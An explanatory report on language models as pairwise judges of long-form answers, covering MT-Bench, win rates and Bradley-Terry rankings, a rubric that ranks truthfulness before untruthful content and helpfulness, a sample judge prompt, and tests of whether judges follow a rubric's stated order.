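# Language models as pairwise judges of truthfulness and helpfulness in long-form answers

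## How a language model compares two long answers

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to write new text in response to a prompt. Chatbots use these models to answer questions, but the models can also evaluate answers. A developer gives the model a question, two answers and some criteria, and asks which answer is better. A model used this way is called a *judge*, and its *rubric* is the written criteria plus any rule for combining them.

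Developers began using language models as judges because the alternatives work poorly for *long-form answers*, which run to a paragraph or more and make many separate claims. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, but two good answers to an open question may share very few words. Human raters read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as a substitute for human raters, and many later judge prompts resemble the one written for it.

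### One judgment, step by step

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions in eight categories, including creative writing and mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. In one case in the study, GPT-4 judged answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to a question about business etiquette in Japan. Each answer had seven bullet points.

Software first assembles the prompt, with the instructions at the top, followed by the question and then the two answers between markers that label them A and B. The labels hide the names of the models that wrote the answers.

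The instructions contain the rubric. The MT-Bench prompt lists six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It doesn't rank or weight them, so a judge has no guidance on whether one false claim outweighs a lot of detail. A variant for mathematics lists only correctness and helpfulness, again unranked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined several dimensions into a single measure and suggested separating them in future work. The pairwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation without ranking them. The rubric in the next section does rank its criteria. The rest of the MT-Bench instructions tell the judge not to let the order, length or names of the answers influence it.

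Next comes the reasoning, if the developer wants any. The MT-Bench prompt requires a short explanation before the verdict. In the Japan case GPT-4 wrote that both answers were helpful and relevant, then preferred the one from GPT-3.5 because it covered dress code and language, which the other left out. The whole explanation is about coverage, detail and organisation. GPT-4 did not check a single claim, although the answers differ on a checkable one: the first gives bowing as the common greeting, the second a handshake with a bow. (With the answers in the opposite order GPT-4 chose the other one, a kind of failure that a later section takes up.)

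Some prompts ask for a verdict without an explanation. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, includes a "vanilla" judge that returns only a preference, and another that writes its own answer to the question before comparing the two candidates. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on pairs where the better answer was already known. Reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and used less than twice the computation. On a set of deliberately difficult chat pairs, the largest model improved from 60% to 79%, while the smallest stayed below the 50% expected by chance. On safety questions, however, the largest model did better with a detailed rubric and no reasoning (95%) than with reasoning and no rubric (88%). These models are very small by present standards,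 so the size of the gain may not carry over to the judges that developers now use.

The judge gives its verdict last, in a form that a program must be able to read. The MT-Bench prompt asks for A, B, or C for a tie, and the program searches the output for that pattern and ignores everything else. With the default prompt, Zheng and colleagues found the wrong format in 1.2% of outputs from Claude-v1, 2.5% from GPT-3.5, and none from GPT-4. More recently, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has the judge fill in a fixed structure with A, B or TIE and a confidence rating.

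The developer has to decide how to handle a missing or unstable verdict. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) counts an unreadable output as an error. It also runs every pair in both orders and maps the letters back to the original answers, since "A" refers to a different answer after the swap. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has the judge compare each pair three times and takes the majority verdict, counting a three-way split as a tie. These choices affect the final numbers, and a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which ones the developer made.

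### Comparing two answers or scoring one

The procedure above is *pairwise comparison*. In the main alternative, *pointwise scoring*, the judge scores one answer without seeing another. In the MT-Bench version, the prompt lists the same six factors and the judge gives a score from 1 to 10.

Pointwise scoring requires far fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many systems to test. If ten models answer 80 questions, the judge gives 800 scores, one per answer. The same ten models form 45 pairs, which makes 3,600 comparisons, or 7,200 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With fifty models, the judge would give 4,000 scores or make 196,000 comparisons, counting both orders.

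A score of 7 has no fixed meaning. Two answers can both get a 7 even when one is clearly a little better, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than relative verdicts when a developer swaps one judge model for another. Human graders have the same problem. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They chose voting over scoring because they could not get a large crowd of strangers to share one grading standard.

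The two formats can also contradict each other. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. So a developer cannot substitute scores for comparisons and expect the same verdicts.

Some evaluations grade answers both individually and in pairs. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes how the company grades business documents written by models. Judges check each document alone against a list of pass-or-fail requirements, and compare documents in pairs for depth of analysis and for presentation. This division is sensible because whether a report contains the right figure does not depend on what a rival wrote, whereas "deeper" has little meaning without a comparison. Judging truthfulness is more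 like checking a figure than judging depth, which is a reason to ask how well a purely pairwise judge can do it.

A *reward model* is a different kind of scorer from a judge. Developers train it to output a score for an answer, usually with no explanation. Its criteria come from its training data, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes. A prompted judge takes its criteria from the prompt, so only it can switch to a new rubric when someone edits a few sentences.

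### Why long answers are hard to judge

The two answers about Japan fit on one page, but each makes around twenty separate claims about things like when to hand over a business card, whether to slurp, and what to wear. A judge that assessed each claim correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all forty or so claims right only about 13% of the time. Most of the errors would not change the verdict, but some would, especially if the answers were close in quality or the judge misread the one claim that mattered.

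Long answers are also rarely entirely true or entirely false. One may be correct on nineteen points and badly wrong on the twentieth, while another is slightly inaccurate on six. Unless the rubric specifies which is worse, the judge will apply some standard of its own.

Omissions are even harder to judge because there is no sentence to check. Comparing two answers can reveal what one left out if the other included it. GPT-4 detected that one answer lacked advice on dress because the other had it. Comparison is much weaker at revealing what both left out. Neither answer mentions that seating in a Japanese meeting room follows rank, and nothing in either one would bring that omission to a judge's attention.

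A *reference answer*, one known to be correct, would make up for some of this, but open questions often have no single correct text. Two excellent guides to Japanese etiquette could share only half their points, so an answer that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. Some developers therefore check individual claims against outside material. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judges that consult document collections or search engines to check long answers this way.

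*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers used in earlier tests of judges averaged 194 tokens (words or pieces of words) in MT-Bench and 446 in JudgeBench, or a few paragraphs at most. The paper's own collection of research reports, scientific surveys and similar documents averages about 9,250 tokens. At that length, a judge must also notice whether one section contradicts another and whether the document covers all the subtopics it should. The judges tested in the paper were much more reliable on some kinds of document than on others. Much of what researchers know about judges comes from the shorter texts, so applying it to a ten-page report is at best a fair guess.

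### From verdicts to a ranking

A single verdict covers two answers to one question, so a developer comparing two systems collects verdicts on many questions and reports the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that one system won. Ties can be counted as half a win or excluded, and the two methods give different win rates. With several systems, averaging each one's win rate against all the others gives a rough ranking, but a system that was compared mostly with weak ones will look better than it is.

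The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each contestant one number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a-b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. Only the difference between strengths matters, so the analyst is free to set one of them to zero.

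Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B on 75 questions out of 100, and B to a third model, C, on 60 out of 100, but never compares A with C. The odds of B beating C are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so if c is set to 0, b is the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405. The odds of A beating B are 75 to 25, or 3, whose logarithm is 1.099, so a is 0.405 + 1.099 = 1.504. Putting a and c into the formula gives 1/(1+exp(-1.504)), or about 0.82, which predicts that A would beat C on about 82 questions out of 100.

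Real verdicts never fit this neatly, so software searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. This method can require far fewer comparisons than judging every pair. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* ranks 1,271 written arguments from 13,952 judged pairs, out of about 807,000 possible pairs.

The method assumes that the sample of comparisons is unbiased and that a chain of comparisons links every contestant to every other, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Because the method gives each contestant a single number for strength, it also assumes that preferences are transitive. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce those preferences. Li, Dong and colleagues warn that judges sometimes produce such cycles.

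Many public rankings use the Elo scale from chess, which is the same formula in different units, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one. On the late 2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the business-document test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1796, each with a margin of error of about ±10 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on the difference is about ±14 points, so Sonnet 5.5 is probably ahead. But on the usual scale, a 15-point lead corresponds to winning only 52% of comparisons.

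Those margins describe only sampling error. A Bradley-Terry strength estimates how often the judge would prefer a system's answers. If the judge is biased toward confident, detailed prose, more comparisons will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it.

### What developers do with the verdicts

The most visible use of pairwise judges is ranking models. They are also used to choose training data. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) points to learning from AI feedback, in which a judge picks the better of two answers and developers train a model to write more like the winner and less like the loser. The most routine use is testing changes to a chatbot. A team rewrites the chatbot's instructions, runs the old and new versions on the same 500 questions, and asks a judge to compare the answers. If the new version wins 280 times, its win rate is 56%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly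 4 points. The judge probably does prefer the new version, and the team learns this within an hour.

A wrong verdict does more harm in some cases than in others. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that judges are most inconsistent on pairs of nearly equal quality, and that errors on these pairs do little harm to an overall ranking, which depends mainly on pairs that are far apart. They support this with a simulation and two collections of texts rated by people. This is reassuring for someone who publishes a leaderboard, but less helpful to a team checking a small change to its chatbot, because the old and new versions are usually close in quality and nearly every comparison is of the kind judges handle least consistently. When verdicts are used as training data, each wrong verdict becomes a wrong label.

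## A rubric that puts truthfulness first, untruthful content second and helpfulness third

Researchers kept using the unranked MT-Bench prompt for years, for instance in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025). *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) includes a stricter rule for unranked lists of criteria. If one criterion favours A and another favours B, the correct verdict is "underdetermined", because the rubric doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

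One way to rank criteria is a *lexicographic order*, in which each criterion counts only if the answers tie on all the earlier ones. In the rubric below, the judge first compares *truthfulness*, which is how far each answer conveys the true information that the question calls for. If the answers tie, the judge compares *untruthful content*, the number and seriousness of their false or misleading claims. If they tie again, the judge compares *helpfulness*, which includes relevance, completeness and clarity. No published judge prompt seems to use exactly this order. The rubric is this report's own construction, although most of its parts have appeared elsewhere.

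### Earlier rankings of the same criteria

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote paragraph-length answers with references. For *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, spending roughly ten minutes on each pair. They considered five criteria in descending order of priority: unsupported information; whether the answer dealt with the core question; additional helpful information; coherence and citation errors; and irrelevant material, which could move up the list in extreme cases. The order was a guide, and the instructions told contractors to use their best judgment.

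Contractors judged only whether each claim was *supported*, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to research the facts themselves, because Nakano and colleagues thought that would be too difficult and subjective. Support is easier to check than truth, but a true claim may lack a reference, and a reliable source is sometimes wrong.

A new group of contractors worked from much shorter instructions for a comparison with popular answers from Reddit. They rated accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, in no stated order, and used a search engine to check claims that weren't obvious. Nakano and colleagues considered the results from the detailed instructions more meaningful, partly because short instructions make it hard to know which criteria decided a rating.

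OpenAI's next project used two opposite orders. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained on rankings by about 40 contractors. For the training data, contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers worried that a model trained on the second order might learn to refuse innocent requests. (A later section covers training on ranked goals.)

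Under InstructGPT's evaluation order, a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small loss of truthfulness, so the order is not lexicographic. Contractors were to prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice.

The closest published match to this rubric is in *RAG-QA Arena* (2024), where Han, Zhang and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to human raters and language-model judges. Truthfulness was the primary criterion, and helpfulness counted only when truthfulness could not decide between the answers. Truthful information counted only if it helped answer the question. The step-by-step guidelines, however, began with untruthful content. A wholly truthful answer beat a partly untruthful one, and if both contained untruthful content, the one with less of it won. Raters and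 judges were then to compare the amount of truthful or helpful information.

In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) wrote two judge prompts to test NAVINDEX, which finds the relevant clauses in a set of legal documents. One prompt has no reference answer and lists its criteria in order of importance: factual correctness, completeness, specificity, honesty about uncertainty and clarity. Under this prompt, an answer with one wrong fact loses to a shorter answer with none. The other prompt includes a verified reference answer. Its first criterion is whether an answer contains the key facts in the reference, and its second is whether the answer avoids claims that the reference contradicts or doesn't support. Completeness comes third, and correct handling of questions the documents don't answer comes fourth.

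The prompt with a reference answer is close to the three-step order, but its first criterion covers both missing and wrong facts, and it has no criterion for clarity. Most open questions also lack the reference answer it needs. One of the researchers audited 15 verdicts from a test run and found nine clearly correct, four debatable and two probably wrong. This sample is too small to show whether ranking the criteria improved the judge.

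### Why the first two criteria are separate

A writer can avoid every falsehood by writing nothing. TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, counts "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative. The largest WebGPT model answered 75% of the questions truthfully but only 54% both truthfully and informatively, so about a fifth of its answers were truthful but uninformative. Nakano and colleagues had cut the WebGPT answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left 74 of them empty, and these also counted as truthful.

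In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) measured truth and falsehood separately. They asked Chinese models 90 questions on politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and compared several techniques for getting more honest answers. A grading model checked each answer against a list of known facts and recorded whether it mentioned, omitted or contradicted each one.

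Without any intervention, the smaller of the two main models mentioned 14% of the facts, and 45% of its answers contradicted at least one. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse raised these figures to 25% and 58%. Another technique, in which the model continues a message written in the user's voice, lowered them to 9% and 15%. Removing refusals is therefore the best of the three conditions for conveying truths and the worst for avoiding falsehoods, while the user's-voice technique is the reverse.

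The other graders in the same study combine the two things in one number. To select the questions, a grader scored accuracy from 0 for false to 100 for correct, ignored omissions and gave every refusal 50. A later "honesty score" goes down for both missing facts and false claims, so an answer that omits facts and one that makes false claims can both get 60. None of the graders compares answers in pairs. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses labels instead of scores, and its judge labels a refusal "ambiguous" rather than truthful or deceptive.

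Suppose someone asks why February sometimes has 29 days, and a judge sees three answers.

The rich answer explains that the Earth takes about 365.24 days to circle the Sun, so a calendar of 365-day years would drift by about a day every four years. It describes Julius Caesar's leap day and the reform of 1582, which made 1900 an ordinary year and 2000 a leap year. It also falsely states that all of Europe adopted the reform in 1582. Britain did not adopt it until 1752.

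The short answer is one sentence, and it is entirely true: the Earth's orbit takes nearly a quarter of a day more than 365 days, so an extra day about every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. The third answer is a polite refusal that suggests looking in an encyclopedia.

With grades from 0 to 4, where a higher number is always better, a judge might mark them like this:

| Answer | Truthfulness | Freedom from falsehood | Helpfulness | Place with truthfulness first | Place with untruthful content first |
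|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, with one error | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1st | 3rd |
| Short and clean | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2nd | 1st |
| Polite refusal | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |

If the rubric puts untruthful content first, the short answer wins, which many readers would accept. But the refusal also beats the rich answer, because the rich answer makes one mistake about the spread of a calendar. This second result is the main reason to put truthfulness first.

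A thorough answer can contain a dangerous mistake. A chatbot asked how a painkiller works might explain the mechanism correctly and then give a maximum dose that could kill someone. The "strict" rubric in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes any material factual error grounds for rejecting an answer, which is easy to defend for medical questions.

However, putting truthfulness first still penalizes some errors. If the question is about a dose, an answer with the wrong dose fails to convey the most important truth, so it loses on the first criterion. The problem is limited to serious mistakes in side remarks. A developer who works with medical or legal questions can address those by adding a higher criterion under which an answer with a dangerous claim loses to any answer without one, including a refusal.

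The order also depends on defining truthfulness and untruthful content separately. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the judge to pick the more truthful answer, defined as less misleading and free from fabrication, inaccuracy and logical error. A refusal is hard to beat by that definition. If a developer puts truthfulness in this sense first and untruthful content second, the judge counts each false claim twice and counts the truth an answer conveys only as part of helpfulness, the last criterion. In the February example, the rich answer would get 3 on each of the first two criteria and the refusal would get 4, so the refusal would win again.

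Some definitions merge the criteria in other ways. The prompt in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) defines correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors. The truthfulness rubric in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) runs from 0 to 4, and a single false core claim caps the grade at 0.9. Notable omissions and minor errors both put an answer between 2 and 2.9, so a grade of 2.5 doesn't show which fault the judge found. A judge that also graded untruthful content would penalise the minor errors twice.

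### The rule and its scoring formula

*On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) gives the general definition of a lexicographic comparison: compare two alternatives on the most important variable, and go on to the next only if they are equal. Let T be an answer's grade for truthfulness, C its grade for freedom from falsehood and H its grade for helpfulness, each a whole number from 0 to 4. Answer A beats answer B if

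- T is higher for A, or
- T is equal and C is higher for A, or
- T and C are both equal and H is higher for A.

If all three grades are equal, the answers tie. A single score reproduces this rule:

S = 25T + 5C + H

A lead of one grade in T is worth 25 points. The other answer can lead by at most 4 grades in C and 4 in H, worth 24 points together, so the answer with the higher T always scores higher. If T is equal, a lead of one grade in C is worth 5 points, and the other answer can gain at most 4 through H. The score is the three grades read as a base-five number, from 0 to 124. The February answers score 118, 74 and 21. With the weights of T and C exchanged, they score 98, 114 and 101, which gives the other ranking in the table.

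Decreasing weights alone do not guarantee that truthfulness comes first. With 3T + 2C + H, an answer with grades 4, 0 and 0 scores 12, while one with grades 3, 4 and 4 scores 21. The veto for dangerous claims can be included by adding 125D to 25T + 5C + H, where D is 1 if an answer contains no dangerous claims and 0 if it contains any. Since the other terms total at most 124, an answer without dangerous claims always scores higher than one with them.

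The formula works only with whole-number grades. Sprejer and colleagues' rubric uses one decimal place, so a lead of 0.1 in truthfulness would add only 2.5 points to the score, less than one grade in C. Rescaling the weights would fix this, but with 41 possible grades, two answers would rarely tie on truthfulness, so the other criteria would hardly ever matter.

Averages cause a similar problem. A system that leads by 0.1 in average T, the first criterion, but trails by 0.6 in average C ends up half a point behind overall. It is better to use S to decide each pair and then count the wins, because the size of a gap in S has no meaning of its own.

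### How tie margins create cycles

A developer may think it is unfair to let one extra true claim decide a comparison, and may tell the judge to treat answers as tied on truthfulness when they are close. Suppose three answers contain these claims, and a gap of one true claim counts as a tie:

| Answer | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 9 | 1 |
| Z | 8 | 0 |

X and Y tie on truthfulness, so the judge compares false claims and Y wins. Y and Z also tie on truthfulness, and Z wins because it has no false claims. But X has two more true claims than Z, which is outside the margin for a tie, so X beats Z. The judge followed the instructions each time, but the verdicts form a cycle, so none of the three answers is best and no set of Bradley-Terry strengths can fit all three verdicts.

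This happens because X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, but X is not close to Z. The InstructGPT exception can produce the same result. If a second output is slightly less truthful than the first but much more helpful, and a third differs from the second in the same way, then the second beats the first and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third, because the total loss of truthfulness is no longer slight.

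Converting the counts to grades first removes the cycle. If 9 or 10 true claims earn a 4 and 7 or 8 earn a 3, then X and Y tie on truthfulness and both beat Z. Y then beats X because it makes fewer false claims. However, the boundary between grades is arbitrary. X has one more true claim than Y, and Y has one more than Z, but only the difference between Y and Z changes the grade.

This works only if an answer gets the same grade whichever answer it is compared with. A judge may grade Y more harshly when comparing it with X than with Z, and cycles can then return. Cycles in real verdicts can also come from ordinary inconsistency, which the section on repeat tests covers.

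### A sample prompt

The following prompt puts the rule into practice. Software would add the question and the two answers at the end.

```
You will see a question and two answers, A and B. Decide which answer
is better by the rule below.

The judge first lists the main points a good answer would contain and marks the most important one. It then lists the false or misleading claims in each answer and labels each one SERIOUS or TRIVIAL. An error is serious if a reader who believed it would misunderstand the answer to the question or could come to harm.

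Grade each answer from 0 to 4 on three criteria. Use whole numbers.
Match each answer to the descriptions, not to the other answer.

TRUTHFULNESS: how much of the true information that the question calls
for does the answer convey?
4 = all or nearly all of the main points
3 = the most important point and most of the others
2 = the most important point and few of the others
1 = some relevant truth, but not the most important point
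0 = no relevant truth, as in a bare refusal

FREEDOM FROM FALSEHOOD: how free is the answer from false or misleading
claims?
4 = no false or misleading claims
3 = trivial errors only
2 = one serious error
1 = several serious errors
0 = mostly false

HELPFULNESS: how well does the answer serve the person who asked?
4 = relevant, clear and easy to use
3 = good, with minor faults
2 = usable with some effort
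1 = of little use
0 = of no use

Do not penalise doubt about something that is really uncertain. If an answer expresses doubt about a settled fact, do not count that fact as conveyed. If the question rests on a false premise, the most important point is the correction. An omission lowers truthfulness, but it lowers freedom from falsehood only if it makes something in the answer misleading. If you cannot tell whether a claim is true, list it, but count it neither as a true point nor as an error. Ignore length, formatting, tone and the order of the answers.

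The answer with the higher truthfulness grade wins. If the truthfulness grades are equal, the answer with the higher grade for freedom from falsehood wins. If those grades are also equal, the answer with the higher helpfulness grade wins. If all three are equal, the verdict is TIE, and the judge should not look for a reason to break it.

Reply in this form:
Main points:
Errors in A:
Errors in B:
Unverifiable claims:
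Truthfulness: grade of A, grade of B, verdict (A, B or TIE)
Freedom from falsehood: grade of A, grade of B, verdict
Helpfulness: grade of A, grade of B, verdict
Overall: A, B or TIE
```

The judge lists the main points first because comparing the two answers won't reveal what both left out. The list comes from the judge's own knowledge, so it will be poor on subjects the judge knows poorly. If a developer has a reference answer, its key facts can replace the list. Because the truthfulness grade is tied to the main points, an answer gains nothing from true statements the question didn't call for.

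Each grade has a description because a bare number has no fixed meaning, and the grades are whole numbers so that answers can tie. The instruction to match answers to the descriptions is meant to keep an answer's grade from shifting between comparisons, which would bring back cycles. The helpfulness descriptions are vaguer than the others, but this matters less because helpfulness counts last. Completeness falls partly under truthfulness and partly under helpfulness, but this overlap is also fairly harmless, since helpfulness matters only between answers that have already tied on the facts they convey. The second criterion is called "freedom from falsehood" so that 4 is the best grade on every criterion.

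A simple count of errors would give a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose. InstructGPT's contractors made a similar distinction when two outputs were equally helpful but wrong in different ways. They ranked the one more likely to harm the user lower, and marked a tie if this was unclear. Under the sample prompt, an answer with ten trivial errors still gets a 3, which is higher than the grade for an answer with one serious error. This is debatable, and a developer who disagrees can add "or many trivial errors" to the description of grade 2.

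The instructions on hedging borrow from two sources. The truthfulness rubric in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gives high scores for appropriate uncertainty and does not penalise a correct answer for being cautious, brief or hedged. The sample prompt keeps the protection for justified caution but not for brevity, because a short answer may omit what the question calls for. Ouyang and colleagues addressed hedging on questions with a false premise. If a user asks why a politician went to jail when she never did, the answer should reject the premise rather than claim that the reasons are unclear.

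An omission normally leaves out true content without adding false content, and counting it under both criteria would bring back the double counting. The exception covers half-truths. For example, "This plant is safe to eat" is misleading if the plant is safe only when cooked.

Han and colleagues counted a claim as untruthful if its truth was hard to determine, and WebGPT's contractors ranked unsupported information first among the faults. Those rules suit a setting where answers come from supplied documents. A judge working from memory may fail to recognise a claim only because its own knowledge is limited. The sample prompt treats unverifiable claims as neutral, which avoids penalising specialist answers but also lets invented details go unpenalised when the judge can't check them. A person or a search tool can follow up the list of unverifiable claims.

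The instruction to ignore length, formatting and tone resembles one in both of Hany and colleagues' prompts. The experiments on altered answers test whether such instructions work. Hany and colleagues' prompts also allow ties freely, and the one without a reference instructs the judge not to break them artificially. In one of their tests, the judge declared a tie on all 20 questions. A tie can mean that both answers are right or both are wrong, but the grades in the sample output distinguish a tie at 4 from a tie at 0.

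The judge gives a verdict on each criterion before its overall verdict because a language model writes its output in sequence, so the earlier verdicts can influence the overall one. WebGPT's contractors likewise rated unsupported information, usefulness and coherence before giving an overall rating, although for most of the project these steps were optional 90% of the time. A program can also apply the rubric's order of priority to the criterion verdicts and flag any reply whose overall verdict disagrees with the result.

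### One prompt or a judge for each criterion

The sample prompt covers all the criteria at once. The alternative is to give each criterion its own judge and combine the results with a program. *TrustJudge* (2025) has one prompt for comparing two answers on factual accuracy alone and another for scoring a single answer on helpfulness alone. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) includes both designs, with one template for checking requirements one at a time and another for checking them together.

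The usual argument for using a separate judge for each criterion is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others. Psychologists first described it in human raters, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites it as the reason for judging one criterion at a time in its main tests. For a rubric that puts truth first, the danger is that fluent writing will make an answer seem more truthful than it is.

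The order in which a prompt lists its criteria can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied this order for judges that scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four. The scores changed by a statistically significant amount in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. These judges scored answers one at a time, not in pairs, and the changes may have been small. Still, a developer who combines this rubric's criteria in one prompt can't assume that the position of truthfulness in the list has no effect on the grades.

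Separate judges also don't have to apply the ranking, because the program does. This need not take three times as many calls, since the program can check truthfulness first and stop if one answer wins. If truthfulness settles 60% of pairs and untruthful content another 25%, the program calls the second judge for 40% of pairs and the third for 15%, an average of 1.55 calls per pair. Checking every fact separately takes far more calls. Casademunt and colleagues had more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions, about 17 each, so comparing two answers fact by fact would take around 34 calls.

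Sprejer and colleagues tested a panel of ten judges, one for each of ten criteria, on 2,000 answers. A simple average of the ten scores explained 50% of the variation in an overall preference score, against 35% for the best single judge. A small neural network trained to combine the scores explained 58%. This is limited evidence for using separate judges, because the preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child and a professor. The best single judge was also given only one criterion, and the experiment did not include a judge with the whole rubric. A learned combination also doesn't preserve the rubric's ranking of criteria, since a high enough score for clarity can make up for a false claim.

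Separate judges may disagree about the facts. The truthfulness judge might credit an answer for a claim that another judge marks as false. A sensible compromise is to have one model call list the claims and mark each as true, false or unverifiable, then give that list to the judges that grade each criterion. The judges will then work from the same facts, but if the list wrongly marks as true the claim that all of Europe changed its calendar in 1582, every grade will be based on that mistake.

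## Tests of whether judges follow the order a rubric states

The sample prompt has a judge grade both answers on three criteria, then work out the winner from the grades. A judge can mistake a false claim for a true one when grading, or grade correctly and still name the wrong winner. The verdict alone doesn't show which mistake it made. TradeoffBench, a test published in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (November 2026), rules out the first mistake by giving judges the correct grades.

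### Applying a rule to known grades

TradeoffBench uses answers to simple problems, such as which of two numbers is larger. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program wrote the answers to fit chosen grades and then checked them, so the grades are certain. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but A exceeds the word limit and B leaves out a required fact. In the main test, the judge sees only a list of results, without the answers. For this pair, the list shows that A alone passed the second criterion, B alone passed the fourth, and the two tied on the rest.

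The judge must apply *strict dominance*, under which an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must reply "underdetermined". The prompt forbids weights, priorities and majority votes.

Six open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged the pairs without reasoning first. All six were right on all 2,855 pairs in which one answer dominated or the grades were equal, but every model sometimes named a winner on the 1,345 pairs with a conflict. Mistral-Small-24B did so in 9% of conflicts, GLM-4-9B in 81%, and the other four in 10% to 26%.

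The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all of them were for the answer that led on more criteria, although the prompt forbade deciding by majority. When each answer led on the same number of criteria, no choice stayed with the same answer. Many of the other violations depended on position. GLM-4-9B chose the answer labelled A in both orders on 766 pairs, and Mistral-Small-24B chose the majority winner only when it was labelled A.

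A judge that counts how many criteria each answer wins, instead of following their ranking, would sometimes reach a different verdict. Each of the three criteria can favour A, favour B or be tied, which makes 27 patterns. Counting and ranking give the same verdict in 19 of them. In six, counting gives a tie where ranking gives a winner. In the other two, they give opposite winners, because one answer leads on truthfulness and the other leads on both untruthful content and helpfulness. The rich and short answers about February fit this last pattern, so a judge that counted would choose the short one.

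Reasoning almost eliminated violations of the rubric's order. The researchers let three models reason before judging every possible pattern of five criteria, in three formats. The models broke the order in 2 of 9,720 judgments. In one, the reasoning left out a criterion. In the other, the reasoning noted that four criteria conflicted with one, but the judgment still followed the four. Reasoning also increased the length of the longest reply from 17 tokens to about 1,500.

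When models judged without reasoning, the format of the grades made a large difference. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 79% of conflicts when the grades were words, 28% when they were signed numbers, and 8% when they were in a table with one row per criterion. A developer who can't use reasoning should at least try a table.

### When the judge must also grade the answers

The researchers also showed judges the answers themselves, using 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 presentations. With the dominance rule in the prompt and reasoning enabled, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 presentations and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol never named a winner on these pairs, and it was also right on all 400 presentations without a conflict.

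A second prompt left out the rule and asked GPT-6.1-sol to compare the answers on each criterion and give an overall verdict, with an optional explanation. With this prompt, the model chose a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts, although its own grades showed a conflict every time. In 119 of the 176, it did not state the premise its choice relied on, such as that completeness matters more than brevity, and 52 of those 119 replies contained no explanation.

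Without a stated rule, GPT-6.1-sol mostly counted how many criteria favored each answer. It named a winner in 5% of presentations where one criterion opposed one other, 66% where two opposed one, and 96% where four opposed one. The two prompts also asked for different forms of reply, so the missing rule may not explain the whole change from 0 to 176. Still, a strong judge followed the rule when the prompt included it, and otherwise often sided with the majority of criteria without saying so, which is a good reason to state the order of priority in the prompt.

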